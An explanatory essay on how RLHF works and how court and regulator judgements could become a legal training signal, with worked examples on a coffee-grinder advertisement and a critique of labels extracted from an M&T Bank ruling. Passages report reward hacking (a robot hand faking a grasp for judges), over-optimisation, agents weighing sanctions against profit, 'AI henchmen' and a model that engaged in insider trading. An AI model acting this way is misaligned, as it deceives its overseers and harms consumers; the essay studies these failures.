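# Training AI models with human feedback to act in ways courts and regulators would accept

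## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial intelligence model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores each output accordingly. Further training then moves the first model towards outputs with high scores. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and the other large developers have since used it or a method derived from it.

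The method works the same way whoever the judges are. The best-known experiments used contractors, but a developer could also take judgements from courts, regulators, lawyers or legal texts. A training signal from those sources is legal feedback. A developer might use it to train a model that does legal work well, such as finding precedents or drafting contracts, or a model whose own conduct is lawful, whatever work it is doing. A model that writes an excellent brief on consumer law could still mislead a consumer in its next conversation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI systems that operate in accordance with law and focuses mainly on lawful conduct.

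### From predicting text to comparing answers

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it assigns high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of documents. This pretraining gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

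That further training starts with imitation. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers train the model to predict those answers token by token, much as it earlier predicted web pages. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for the whole procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3 with a team of about 40 contractors, beginning with example answers to some 13,000 prompts.

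Imitation requires someone who can write a good answer, and its training examples don't include bad answers marked as bad. Comparison eases both problems, since people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already shown this with Atari games and simulated robots. Human judges watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. According to OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips directly, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more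 consistently.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons as training data, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The labelers' judgements depended on OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. At one stage they also marked whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. Labelling for lawfulness is likely to raise the same problem, because whether a letter or a piece of code breaks the law often depends on facts outside it.

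### From comparisons to a score

The next step turns the comparisons into a number that a computer can produce for any new answer. Developers take a language model, usually the one that has just been through imitation, and replace its last layer so that it outputs a single score instead of a probability for each token. This is the reward model. They train it to fit a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

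P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between them. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a widening gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo rating system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. In training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the formula converts the gap into a predicted probability of the judge's actual choice. The training procedure then adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise that probability.

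Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model for a letter to a customer who owes money. Draft A states the debt and explains how to dispute it. Draft B is blunter and hints at damage to the customer's credit record. If 75 of 100 lawyers prefer draft A, the odds in its favour are three to one. The difference between the two drafts' scores that reproduces those odds is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

Predictions of which draft a judge will prefer depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and no point on it separates lawful drafts from unlawful ones. Ouyang and colleagues set zero by convention at the average score of their contractors' own answers. The lack of a legal threshold matters a good deal when the judges are lawyers. If both drafts broke the law, most lawyers would still find one less bad,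 and that draft would get the higher score.

The gap also reflects how the judges split, but not why. If a hundred lawyers favour draft A three to one, they might all think it slightly better but sometimes misjudge a close call, or they might disagree about what debt collectors are allowed to write. The Bradley–Terry model treats the two cases alike. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some plain error by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, but this does not account for principled disagreement.

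A reward model can predict the choices of people whose judgements it wasn't trained on, at least when they resemble the people it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. One company had screened and instructed all of these contractors for one project, so the small drop is little guide to how well a reward model trained on, say, defence lawyers' judgements would predict those of prosecutors.

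### Training against the score

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for each and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model itself, and an action is normally a whole answer. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage of InstructGPT, because the reward model now scored the answers in place of the contractors.

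Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that they started with:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it here, one samples answers from the policy, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and averages the results. The average is zero if the two models behave identically and grows large if the policy often writes answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written. The number β sets how heavily a given divergence is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

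With only two possible answers, a little calculus gives the policy that maximises this objective. Write p for the probability that the trained policy produces draft A and q for the probability under the starting model. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Training therefore adds the score gap, divided by β, to the logarithm of the odds. For the shopkeeper's letter the gap is ln 3, so training multiplies the odds on draft A by 3 to the power 1/β.

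| β | Share of draft A if the starting model gives it 50% | Share of draft A if the starting model gives it 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 99.8% |

At β = 1 and from an even start, the policy reproduces the split among the lawyers exactly. As β falls, the same 75 votes lead the policy to write draft A almost every time, because the penalty for doing so becomes small relative to the gain in reward. From an even start, the KL term can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. At β = 0.1 the penalty is therefore at most 0.07, while always writing draft A, instead of choosing either draft with equal probability, raises the average reward by 0.55.

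This is probably not a fault for the letter, because the shopkeeper needs one draft and the one that most lawyers prefer is a sensible choice. It is more worrying when somebody asks whether the hint in draft B is legal. If a quarter of the profession thinks it is, a model that always gives the majority view in the same confident tone has lost information that was in the data. The right-hand column shows the opposite danger. With strong restraint, a habit that was rare in the starting model stays rare even though most of the judges prefer it. Real training runs stop before they reach these optima, so the figures show which way training pushes a model, not what a given model will do.

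Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, trained with the full procedure, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

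### PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation

Several algorithms can optimize this objective. The usual ones sample answers from the policy, then raise the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lower the probability of the rest. They differ in how they estimate the expected score.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional model to estimate the score the policy is likely to get. It also limits each update, so that one batch of answers that scored well by chance cannot change the policy very much. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without this additional model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. This saves memory and suits tasks in which a model can make many attempts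 with little compute.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, also removes the reward model. It uses the equation above in reverse. At the optimum, the score gap between two answers equals β times the change in their log-odds since the start of training. DPO therefore substitutes β times that change for the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the pairs. In the shopkeeper's case, DPO would raise the odds of draft A until β times the change in log-odds reached ln 3. In theory, this produces the same policy as the method that uses a reward model.

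In practice, DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO and GRPO use scores for the policy's current outputs. A fixed set can become outdated as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, one program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up endless identical rallies. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of what the people comparing them wanted. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep judging as the behaviour changes, which is much harder to arrange with a court than with contractors judging a video game.

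In their basic form, all three methods give one score to each complete answer. A model working as an agent, calling software tools over many steps, often gets a single score too, which Lambert describes as arriving after the whole sequence ends. If that score does not reflect an unlawful step in a long and otherwise successful task, training will reinforce that step along with the rest.

### Graders other than people

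Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have looked for other graders, or sources of the score used in training. Much of the early work came from the developer Anthropic, where Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in April 2022 an assistant trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains to legal readers that models of this kind tended to refuse any question near a sensitive subject because annotators had rewarded refusals.

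In December 2022 Bai's group published an alternative, Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, the constitution. A language model criticises and revises its own answers using those principles, and developers train a model to imitate the revised answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle. The rest is ordinary RLHF, with the AI's picks in place of human ones. The first constitution borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The resulting models were less evasive and tended to explain their refusals.

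Written principles appeal to lawyers because they are public text that people can debate and amend, unlike the preferences of forty contractors. Caputo cautions that a single AI grader will apply a phrase more uniformly than a group of people would, but may settle on its core meaning and lose the range of readings that different people bring to hard cases. Lambert makes a similar point in statistical terms, describing human data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. More data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias, because a grader that misreads a principle will misread it in every comparison.

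Some tasks need no judge of either kind, because a short program can check whether a mathematics answer is correct or a piece of code passes certain tests, and award the point. Lambert and his colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in their 2024 work on Tülu 3. Rubrics fall between this automatic checking and a judge's overall opinion. A rubric is a list of criteria for a single prompt, often with weights, which an AI grader checks one at a time. In one of Lambert's examples, a request for five museum exhibits produces ten criteria. Five are hard rules, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts, and five are looser principles, such as whether the language is engaging.

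Leading developers now mix all of these methods. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from both human and AI feedback. Kolt and colleagues describe this feedback as judging outputs against specifications that the developers usually write. Some systems can also consult those specifications before they answer. The companies publish few details, so the clearest recipes come from open models. Tülu 3 used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. DeepSeek's R1, from 2025, relied mainly on automatic checks and finished with a round that combined them with reward models for general preferences. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, the developers of several newer models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, first train separate specialist models for different fields. They then train a single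 final model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the final model writes.

A program can check some legal requirements, such as whether a notice went out within 14 days. But much of the law depends on standards that no program can assess, such as whether somebody took reasonable care, so the score will have to come from people, or from a model that imitates or interprets them.

### Proxies and what goes wrong with them

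Any such score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. It can be good enough to learn from and still be wrong in places. The reward model in RLHF stands in for the contractors' judgement, which stands in for the interests of users the contractors never meet. According to Lambert, even a well-made reward model is at best correlated with how useful the final model is.

Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not serve the purpose behind it. OpenAI reported an early case from the 2017 experiments, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object and people judged its attempts through a camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The judges rewarded what looked like a grasp, which was easier to achieve than a real one. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick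 white lines to the scene so that the judges could see depth.

Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better behaviour. At first the score and the real quality rise together. Later the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls, a pattern researchers have measured. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model may score well even on new prompts, because the fault is in the score. Typical results are long, confident answers that get high scores from the reward model but aren't useful.

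The KL penalty slows this down by keeping the policy near behaviour that the reward model has some basis for scoring, but it cannot correct a score that was wrong from the start. If lawyers consistently prefer careful-sounding letters to lawful ones, a larger β will only make the model learn that mistake more slowly.

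## Choosing the legal standard and whose judgement counts

Someone has to define lawful conduct before a score can stand in for it. "What a court or regulator would accept" doesn't specify which court, which country's law, or whether the court is judging the machine or its owner. Kolt and colleagues treat these as design decisions for the developer, along with how to interpret the law and how much assurance of compliance to demand.

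Suppose an online shop asks an agent to advertise a coffee grinder to customers in Germany and the United States. The grinder has cost 100 (in euros or dollars) for most of the year. Three weeks ago the shop cut the price to 80 for a few days, then raised it back to 100. From tomorrow it will cost 60. The agent drafts "Was 100, now 60: 40% off".

### One advertisement in two countries

The draft is unlawful in Germany. Under the European Union's Price Indication Directive, a shop that announces a price reduction must normally measure it from the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. That price was 80, so the discount is 25%. In the United States, the test in the Federal Trade Commission's guides on deceptive pricing is whether the former price was genuine, meaning that the shop regularly offered the product at that price for a reasonably substantial period. Most of a year at 100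 probably qualifies. A German lawyer should therefore label the sentence bad, and an American lawyer should label it good.

Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. For advertising, the last makes the most sense, since the law is meant to protect the people who read the advertisement. The agent could write a version for each country, or use "25% off" in both. A single version is simpler and would lose the shop only some American sales, but that approach fails whenever two countries' laws are incompatible. It also matters who chooses the jurisdiction, because a shop would have an obvious reason to pick a lenient one.

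The next choice is the area of law. The discount raises a question of consumer law, but the photograph may raise one of copyright, and choosing who sees the advertisement may raise one of data protection. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be "law-following AIs" that rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. That set might not include the law on misleading discounts. O'Keefe had already told a critic of his earlier blog series, which opened with *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, that he meant a defined set of laws and not all of them, so somebody still has to define the set.

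The two pricing laws also differ in form. The German requirement is mostly a rule, which fixes its conditions in advance, so a program with the shop's price history could check it. The American test is a standard, which leaves its conditions to later judgement, so no program can look up what "reasonably substantial" means. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay compares a rule to a hand-written if–then statement, which needs no training data but fails in situations its writer did not foresee, and a standard to a method that generalises from examples. He adds that most legal provisions fall somewhere between the two.

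Even under the 30-day rule, two competent German lawyers could have labelled the same advertisement differently until September 2024. The supermarket chain Aldi Süd printed the 30-day low in its advertisements but calculated the percentage discount from a higher, more recent price. That month, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the discount must be calculated from the 30-day low.

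A final court's ruling carries the most authority, but it may arrive years after the conduct and covers only disputes that somebody chose to litigate. A regulator sees more cases and acts sooner, but a court can overrule it, and its failure to act may reflect a shortage of staff rather than approval. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, puts court opinions first and turns to legal experts for questions that no court has answered. A developer who adopts that order should treat the experts' labels as provisional and replace them when a court rules.

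The last choice arises because these laws place the legal duty on the shop, not the agent. Kolt and colleagues suggest asking what the law would require if the system were human. They find some support for this in recent Californian and New York statutes, which refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and impose legal duties on AI agents directly. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies their central innovation as giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

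The standard "as if it were human" doesn't specify which human. A freelance copywriter working for a shop might reasonably trust the shop's figures, but the shop's owner has the price records and is responsible for the advertisement. If the agent can open those records, the owner is the better comparison.

### Predicting sanctions, applying law and accepting it

The developer still has to decide what to reward the model for. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would. This man does not care about right and wrong, but he wants to know what the courts will do to him. Holmes used "law" to mean only a prediction of what the courts would do.

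The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this leaves out everyone who accepts the rules. These people take what he called the internal point of view. They use a rule to guide their own conduct and to criticise other people's, whether or not anyone is likely to be punished. Hart observed that a judge who works out what the law requires is not forecasting her own decision.

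Suppose that in Germany the "40% off" version for the grinder would earn the shop 5,000 euros more than the "25% off" version. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that somebody takes the shop to court, and that losing would cost 50,000 euros. The expected penalty is 1,000 euros, so a model trained to predict sanctions and weigh them against profit will publish the unlawful "40% off" version.

A model trained to apply the law correctly will conclude that the advertisement is unlawful whatever the odds. But if the grader scores only the legal analysis, the model can earn full marks and still act unlawfully by publishing "40% off" because the shop told it to. A model that also treats the law as a reason to act will publish "25% off" instead.

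Avoiding sanctions can also suppress lawful conduct. Suppose the shop wants to tell American customers, truthfully, that its grinder is quieter than a rival's, and the rival often sues. A 10% chance of a lawsuit that costs 60,000 dollars to defend is an expected cost of 6,000 dollars. If the comparison would bring in 5,000 dollars, the sanction-predicting model leaves the comparison out.

| Training target | "40% off" in Germany (unlawful, seldom punished) | True comparison in the United States (lawful, may provoke a lawsuit) |
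|---|---|---|
| Predicting sanctions | Publishes it | Drops it |
| Applying the law correctly | Calls it unlawful, and may or may not publish it | Calls it lawful, and may or may not publish it |
| Accepting law as a reason to act | Publishes "25% off" instead | Is free to publish it |

A legal reward is a score for an action in a situation, based on how a legal body judged it or would judge it. It should answer the question "If this advertisement came before a competent court, would the court find it unlawful?" rather than "Will anyone punish the shop?", because the answer to the latter depends on how many inspectors there are. Nay places his own approach in Holmes's tradition, but he uses enforcement as information about what a society wants, not as a threat. He counts it as an advantage that an AI agent carrying out a contract need not work out whether breaking it would be profitable,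 which is the calculation that Holmes's "bad man" makes.

Acceptance is harder to train for, because a grader scores what the model did and not why. A model that publishes the lawful advertisement because it is lawful would get the same score as one that publishes it because graders reward it. Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility of AI systems that adopt Hart's internal point of view, as a protection against systems that follow the wording of a law but defeat its purpose. They do not offer a training method. A developer can at least test for something similar by changing the facts about enforcement while keeping the law the same. If the model writes "25% off" when inspectors are active and "40% off" when the agency has closed its office, its conduct depends on the risk of a sanction.

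### The case for law as a target

Much of the argument for using law instead of ordinary preferences concerns who gets to decide. Nay argues that legislatures and courts have an authoritative way of combining many people's views into one, while the alternatives, including surveys, people who label situations as ethical or unethical, and developers' own beliefs, do not. He concedes that law is an imperfect summary of what citizens want, because it partly reflects who has held power in the past, but he considers it the most legitimate source available.

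Nay argues that moral philosophy could not replace law as the standard, because no ethical theory is precise enough to build a system on, there is no agreed way to test one, and philosophers have no settled precedents. Even if developers all agreed on a theory, they would have no way to persuade the public to accept it, whereas people who dislike a law can complain to an elected representative. Kolt and colleagues add that legal institutions often have to give reasons for their decisions, which lets outsiders check them.

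This argument supports using law as the standard more clearly than it supports any particular set of labels. Forty lawyers whom a developer has hired and instructed have no authority to make law, so their labels have the law's legitimacy only to the extent that they match what courts and lawmakers have decided, and somebody has to check that they do.

A second attraction is that the law is kept up to date at public expense. Kolt and colleagues point out that when a legislature amends a statute, the target changes without any action by the developer, but a model already trained on the old law does not update itself. A reward model fitted to German lawyers' labels from early 2024 might still score Aldi Süd's method of calculating discounts as acceptable. O'Keefe and colleagues expect capable agents to find the applicable law, track changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. Current systems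 can already search for statutes and decisions. Developers may therefore do better to reward an agent for checking the law than for remembering it.

Law has also long dealt with instructions that do not cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares designing a reward to writing a contract. The parties to a contract cannot foresee every event, and a reward designer cannot put a value on every action in every situation. Contracts still work because people read them against a background of law and custom. If the shop tells its agent to sell as many grinders as possible, the instruction does not mention fake customer reviews, but a decent human copywriter would know not to write them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system must likewise count it against an action if human communities regard that action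 as wrong.

Nay takes up the comparison but disagrees about the remedy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI that can replicate the human thought processes involved, while Nay would use legal materials, especially standards such as "reasonable" and "material". Courts have applied these standards so often that a model could learn them from past decisions. His main example is fiduciary duty, which obliges investment advisers, company directors and others to put the interests of the people they serve before their own. By default, any gain a fiduciary makes through the relationship belongs to the client, so the fiduciary has a reason to disclose it and ask for consent. If the shop's agent preferred one advertising platform because that platform paid the agent's developer a commission, the duty would require the agent to say so, even though the shop's instructions never mentioned commissions.

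O'Keefe and colleagues put more weight on the danger of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principal (the person or body they act for) and willing to break the law on the principal's behalf. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government that replaced them with henchmen would lose that check. Making the principal liable afterwards would not restore it, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before anyone gives agents government power, there should be proof that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

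O'Keefe and colleagues argue that programmers no longer have to translate law into code, because language models can read statutes as written. They are responding to an older objection that programmers could never do this translation. The proposal has since attracted other researchers. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) has 32 authors, including three of the four who wrote the original article.

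Caputo is more interested in how judges reason than in the content of the law. A judge begins with rules, looks for the pattern in earlier cases and extends it to the new one. If several extensions fit equally well, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. Caputo argues that a language model does something similar, using training data in place of precedent, and that developers could borrow from legal theory when deciding how a model should handle cases its instructions don't cover. The analogy is limited in a way that matters for training, because a judge's decision can be appealed and can bind later courts, while a model's answer to one user normally can't be appealed and sets no precedent.

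Caputo and O'Keefe also contributed to Kolt and colleagues' survey, so the agreement among these works is less independent than it looks.

### Objections and replies

One objection to using the law as the standard is that it is too weak, since it does not forbid most unkindness or bad advice and does not cover many questions that people care about. Kolt and colleagues accept this and describe legal compliance as a lower bound, necessary but not sufficient. Nay likewise leaves room for ethics where the law does not provide an answer. The reply is fair, but a lower bound is awkward to express in RLHF. If the developer simply adds a legal score to a helpfulness score, a high enough helpfulness score can offset a low legal score, so legal compliance no longer acts as a lower bound.

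A critic of O'Keefe's blog series had a different worry, that law adds nothing because an AI system that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea. This is much less convincing when the preferences belong to someone who gains at others' expense, such as the shop, which would like its customers to believe in a 40% discount. Nay makes the general point that some people will instruct an AI agent to harm others, and public law exists largely to benefit people who are not party to the instruction.

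Obeying the law can also be wrong. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about cases such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through the democratic process. A system could erode the rule of law by picking which laws to obey, but it could also entrench an unjust law if it never resists. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights law as a possible backstop.

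That seems right for the extreme cases, but it somewhat weakens the argument from legitimacy, because somebody must decide when the backstop applies, and at present that would be the developer. The argument is weakest in countries without democratic lawmaking, where a developer may face the strongest pressure to comply with local law.

Legislators wrote these laws for people. Many offences require intent, and it is unclear what it would mean for an AI agent to intend to deceive a customer. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts do not transfer easily and that the law may need amending. In the meantime, a developer could begin with requirements that don't depend on a state of mind, such as the 30-day pricing rule, where a wrong percentage is wrong whatever anyone intended.

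Enforcement is a harder problem, because lawmakers expect to catch only some offenders and write the rules accordingly. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit, even with a dying passenger, would be following a stricter rule than lawmakers intended. Defences such as necessity leave some room for such cases, so a legal reward ought to include defences as well as prohibitions. Kolt and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which conduct that is harmless from one person becomes harmful when vast numbers of fast agents engage in it. There may be no statute against it yet, in which case labels drawn from existing law will mark it as acceptable.

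Finally, courts disagree. Kolt and colleagues reply that any instructions in ordinary language are open to dispute, including the ones developers write now, and that law at least has ways of settling disputes, such as precedent, appeals and accepted methods of interpretation. This is a good reply if the alternative is a company's list of principles. It helps less with labelling, because most of what an agent does will never reach a court. For those cases the developer has only expert opinions, which may be divided. If seven lawyers out of ten think an advertisement is lawful, the record should show that split and what they disagreed about, since a dispute over the facts calls for more evidence, while a dispute over the law may have no answer yet.

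### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written about law

Each company publishes a document describing how its models should behave and uses it in training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) included the rule "Comply with applicable laws", which said that a model should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. The February 2025 revision kept the heading. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* listed it among the platform rules, which took priority over developer and user requests. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI renamed this top level "Root" in September 2025 to make clear which parts of the document no conversation can override. The notes on the August 2026 update mention new guidance on teenagers and on false premises, but no change to the rule on law.

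The word "applicable" makes the rule harder to obey. The agent in the grinder case would have to work out that German pricing law governs one audience and American law the other.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Holmes's bad man has a similar motive, since he obeys the law only to avoid its penalties. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the model should follow a ranked set of instructions rather than treat the stated goals as direct instructions. A company can adopt a rule because it fears lawsuits and still want its model to obey the rule when no lawsuit is likely.

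Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and has final authority over the company's other guidance. Kolt and colleagues note that, unlike the first constitution, this version does not incorporate legal texts. It does mention law in a passage on power, which says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, just as "an employee might refuse to violate antitrust law". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, calls this encouragement of conscientious refusal the most striking thing in the document.

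An employee who defies an employer to obey antitrust law has something like Hart's internal point of view. But the test in that passage is legitimacy, not legality. A lawful scheme to seize power could fail the test, which would not apply to a false discount on a coffee grinder.

O'Keefe and colleagues see developers' instructions to obey the law as a sign that the industry already considers law-following agents a reasonable goal. Kolt and colleagues are more reserved, arguing that developers do not specifically design current systems to respect the law and citing an experiment in which a language model engaged in insider trading.

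## Turning court decisions into reward data

A court opinion, the document in which a judge gives a decision and the reasons for it, can be used as legal feedback in training only after somebody has worked out who did what, in what circumstances, and how the court judged it. The opinion may run to dozens of pages, cover several acts by several people, and spend much of its length on other cases.

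In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) tried to automate turning court decisions on fiduciary duty into reward data. His eventual aim was "reinforcement learning with legal feedback", in which courts would replace ordinary raters.

### From 18,000 opinions to 500

The legal data company Fastcase supplied more than 18,000 opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. The opinions came from US federal district courts and state courts and dated from January 2018 to December 2022. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most extensively.

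Nay then had text-davinci-003, at the time OpenAI's newest language model, convert each opinion into a series of steps. Each step consists of the state (the relevant circumstances), the action that an alleged fiduciary or a related person took, and the court's legal reward for that action. The opinions were too long for the model to process at once, so it worked through them in pieces and carried a short memory forward. He prompted it to leave out material unrelated to the facts, such as discussion of other cases. Finally, the model reviewed its own output, and Nay dropped the opinions for which it was not confident that the result described real fiduciary obligations. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

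One of them concerned M&T Bank, whose employees had a 401(k) plan, an American retirement savings scheme run through the employer. Some of the funds on offer belonged to the bank's own group, and the employees complained that these were expensive and performed badly. Nay prints six steps from the opinion. The first two, in shortened form, are:

| State | Action | Legal reward for the bank |
|---|---|---|
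| M&T Bank sponsors the plan. A committee administers it and is its named fiduciary. | The bank appointed or removed members of the committee. | Unsure |
| The plan offered between 23 and 34 investment options. | After buying the company Wilmington Trust, the bank added six of its expensive, poorly performing funds. | Negative |

The other four steps are all negative.

To test a model, Nay gave it the state and the action and asked it to predict the reward as positive, negative or unsure. He scored only the steps labelled positive or negative, which were about equally common, so always answering "positive" would have been right about 50% of the time. Curie, a small OpenAI model from 2020, scored 27%. Text-davinci-002 scored 73%. Text-davinci-003 scored 78% overall and 81% on the answers in which it expressed more confidence.

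These models are long obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Picking an answer at random would have scored only 33%, because the three options included "unsure", which was never correct on the steps that counted. Curie's score is therefore not as poor as it looks. The best score may be inflated, because text-davinci-003 wrote the labels Nay tested it on. Some of its lead over the older model may be agreement with its own interpretation of the opinions. A team of paralegals was still checking the labels when Nay published.

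Nay tested only prediction and did not train a policy on the labels, so his results do not show whether legal feedback makes a model act more lawfully.

### What the bank ruling decided

Nay does not name the case, but the wording of his example matches a ruling that Judge Frank Geraci of the federal district court in western New York issued on 11 September 2018. *M&T Bank Workers Advance Suit Over In-House 401(k) Investments* (Castro-Pagan, 2018) identifies the ruling as an order granting part of the defendants' motion to dismiss.

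A defendant normally files a motion to dismiss near the start of a lawsuit, before the two sides have exchanged evidence. The judge assumes that the factual allegations in the complaint are true and dismisses the claim if they would not plausibly amount to a violation. If the claim survives, the plaintiffs still have to prove it, so a decision to let it go forward is not a finding that anyone breached a duty.

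The step about the Wilmington funds comes almost word for word from the employees' complaint, as summarised in the trade magazine PLANSPONSOR's article *Judge Moves Forward Some Claims in M&T Bank Proprietary Funds Suit*. "Expensive" and "poor-performing" are the employees' words, and three of the six steps open with "Plaintiffs allege". Geraci allowed the claim about the Wilmington funds to proceed against the plan's committee. He also allowed a claim that the committee should have bought cheaper classes of shares in the same funds, though he said the evidence might well show that it had prudent reasons for its choice. He held that it was too early to say what the duty to monitor required. Yet the extracted labels for the share classes and the monitoring are both negative.

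The five negative labels are also attached to the wrong party, M&T Bank. PLANSPONSOR reports that Geraci dismissed the fiduciary claim against the bank because it was not a fiduciary of the plan. The employees had argued that it was one solely because its board appointed or removed the committee's members. The model labelled that action, which is in the first step, "unsure", so the test left out the point on which the bank had won.

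M&T settled for $20.9 million without a trial, and the court gave final approval in September 2020 (Bloomberg Law, 2020). The bank also agreed to have an independent adviser review the affiliated funds. A trial might have gone either way. In a suit over New York University's retirement plans, a judge heard eight days of evidence and found "troubling" deficiencies in how the fiduciaries had done their work, but no proven breach, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *The Recent NYU ERISA Decision and Best Practices for ERISA Fiduciaries* (2018).

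Mistakes of this kind would not average out over a large collection. Castro-Pagan noted that judges had let most of the similar suits against financial companies go forward. A pipeline that reads "the claim may proceed" as "the court disapproves" would mark nearly all of those companies as lawbreakers. What a ruling certifies depends on the stage at which the judge gave it:

| Ruling | What the court decided | Label it supports |
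|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss denied | The allegations, if true, could be a violation | None |
| Motion to dismiss granted | The claim fails even if the allegations are true | "Lawful" only if the reason concerns the conduct, and not a missed deadline or the wrong defendant |
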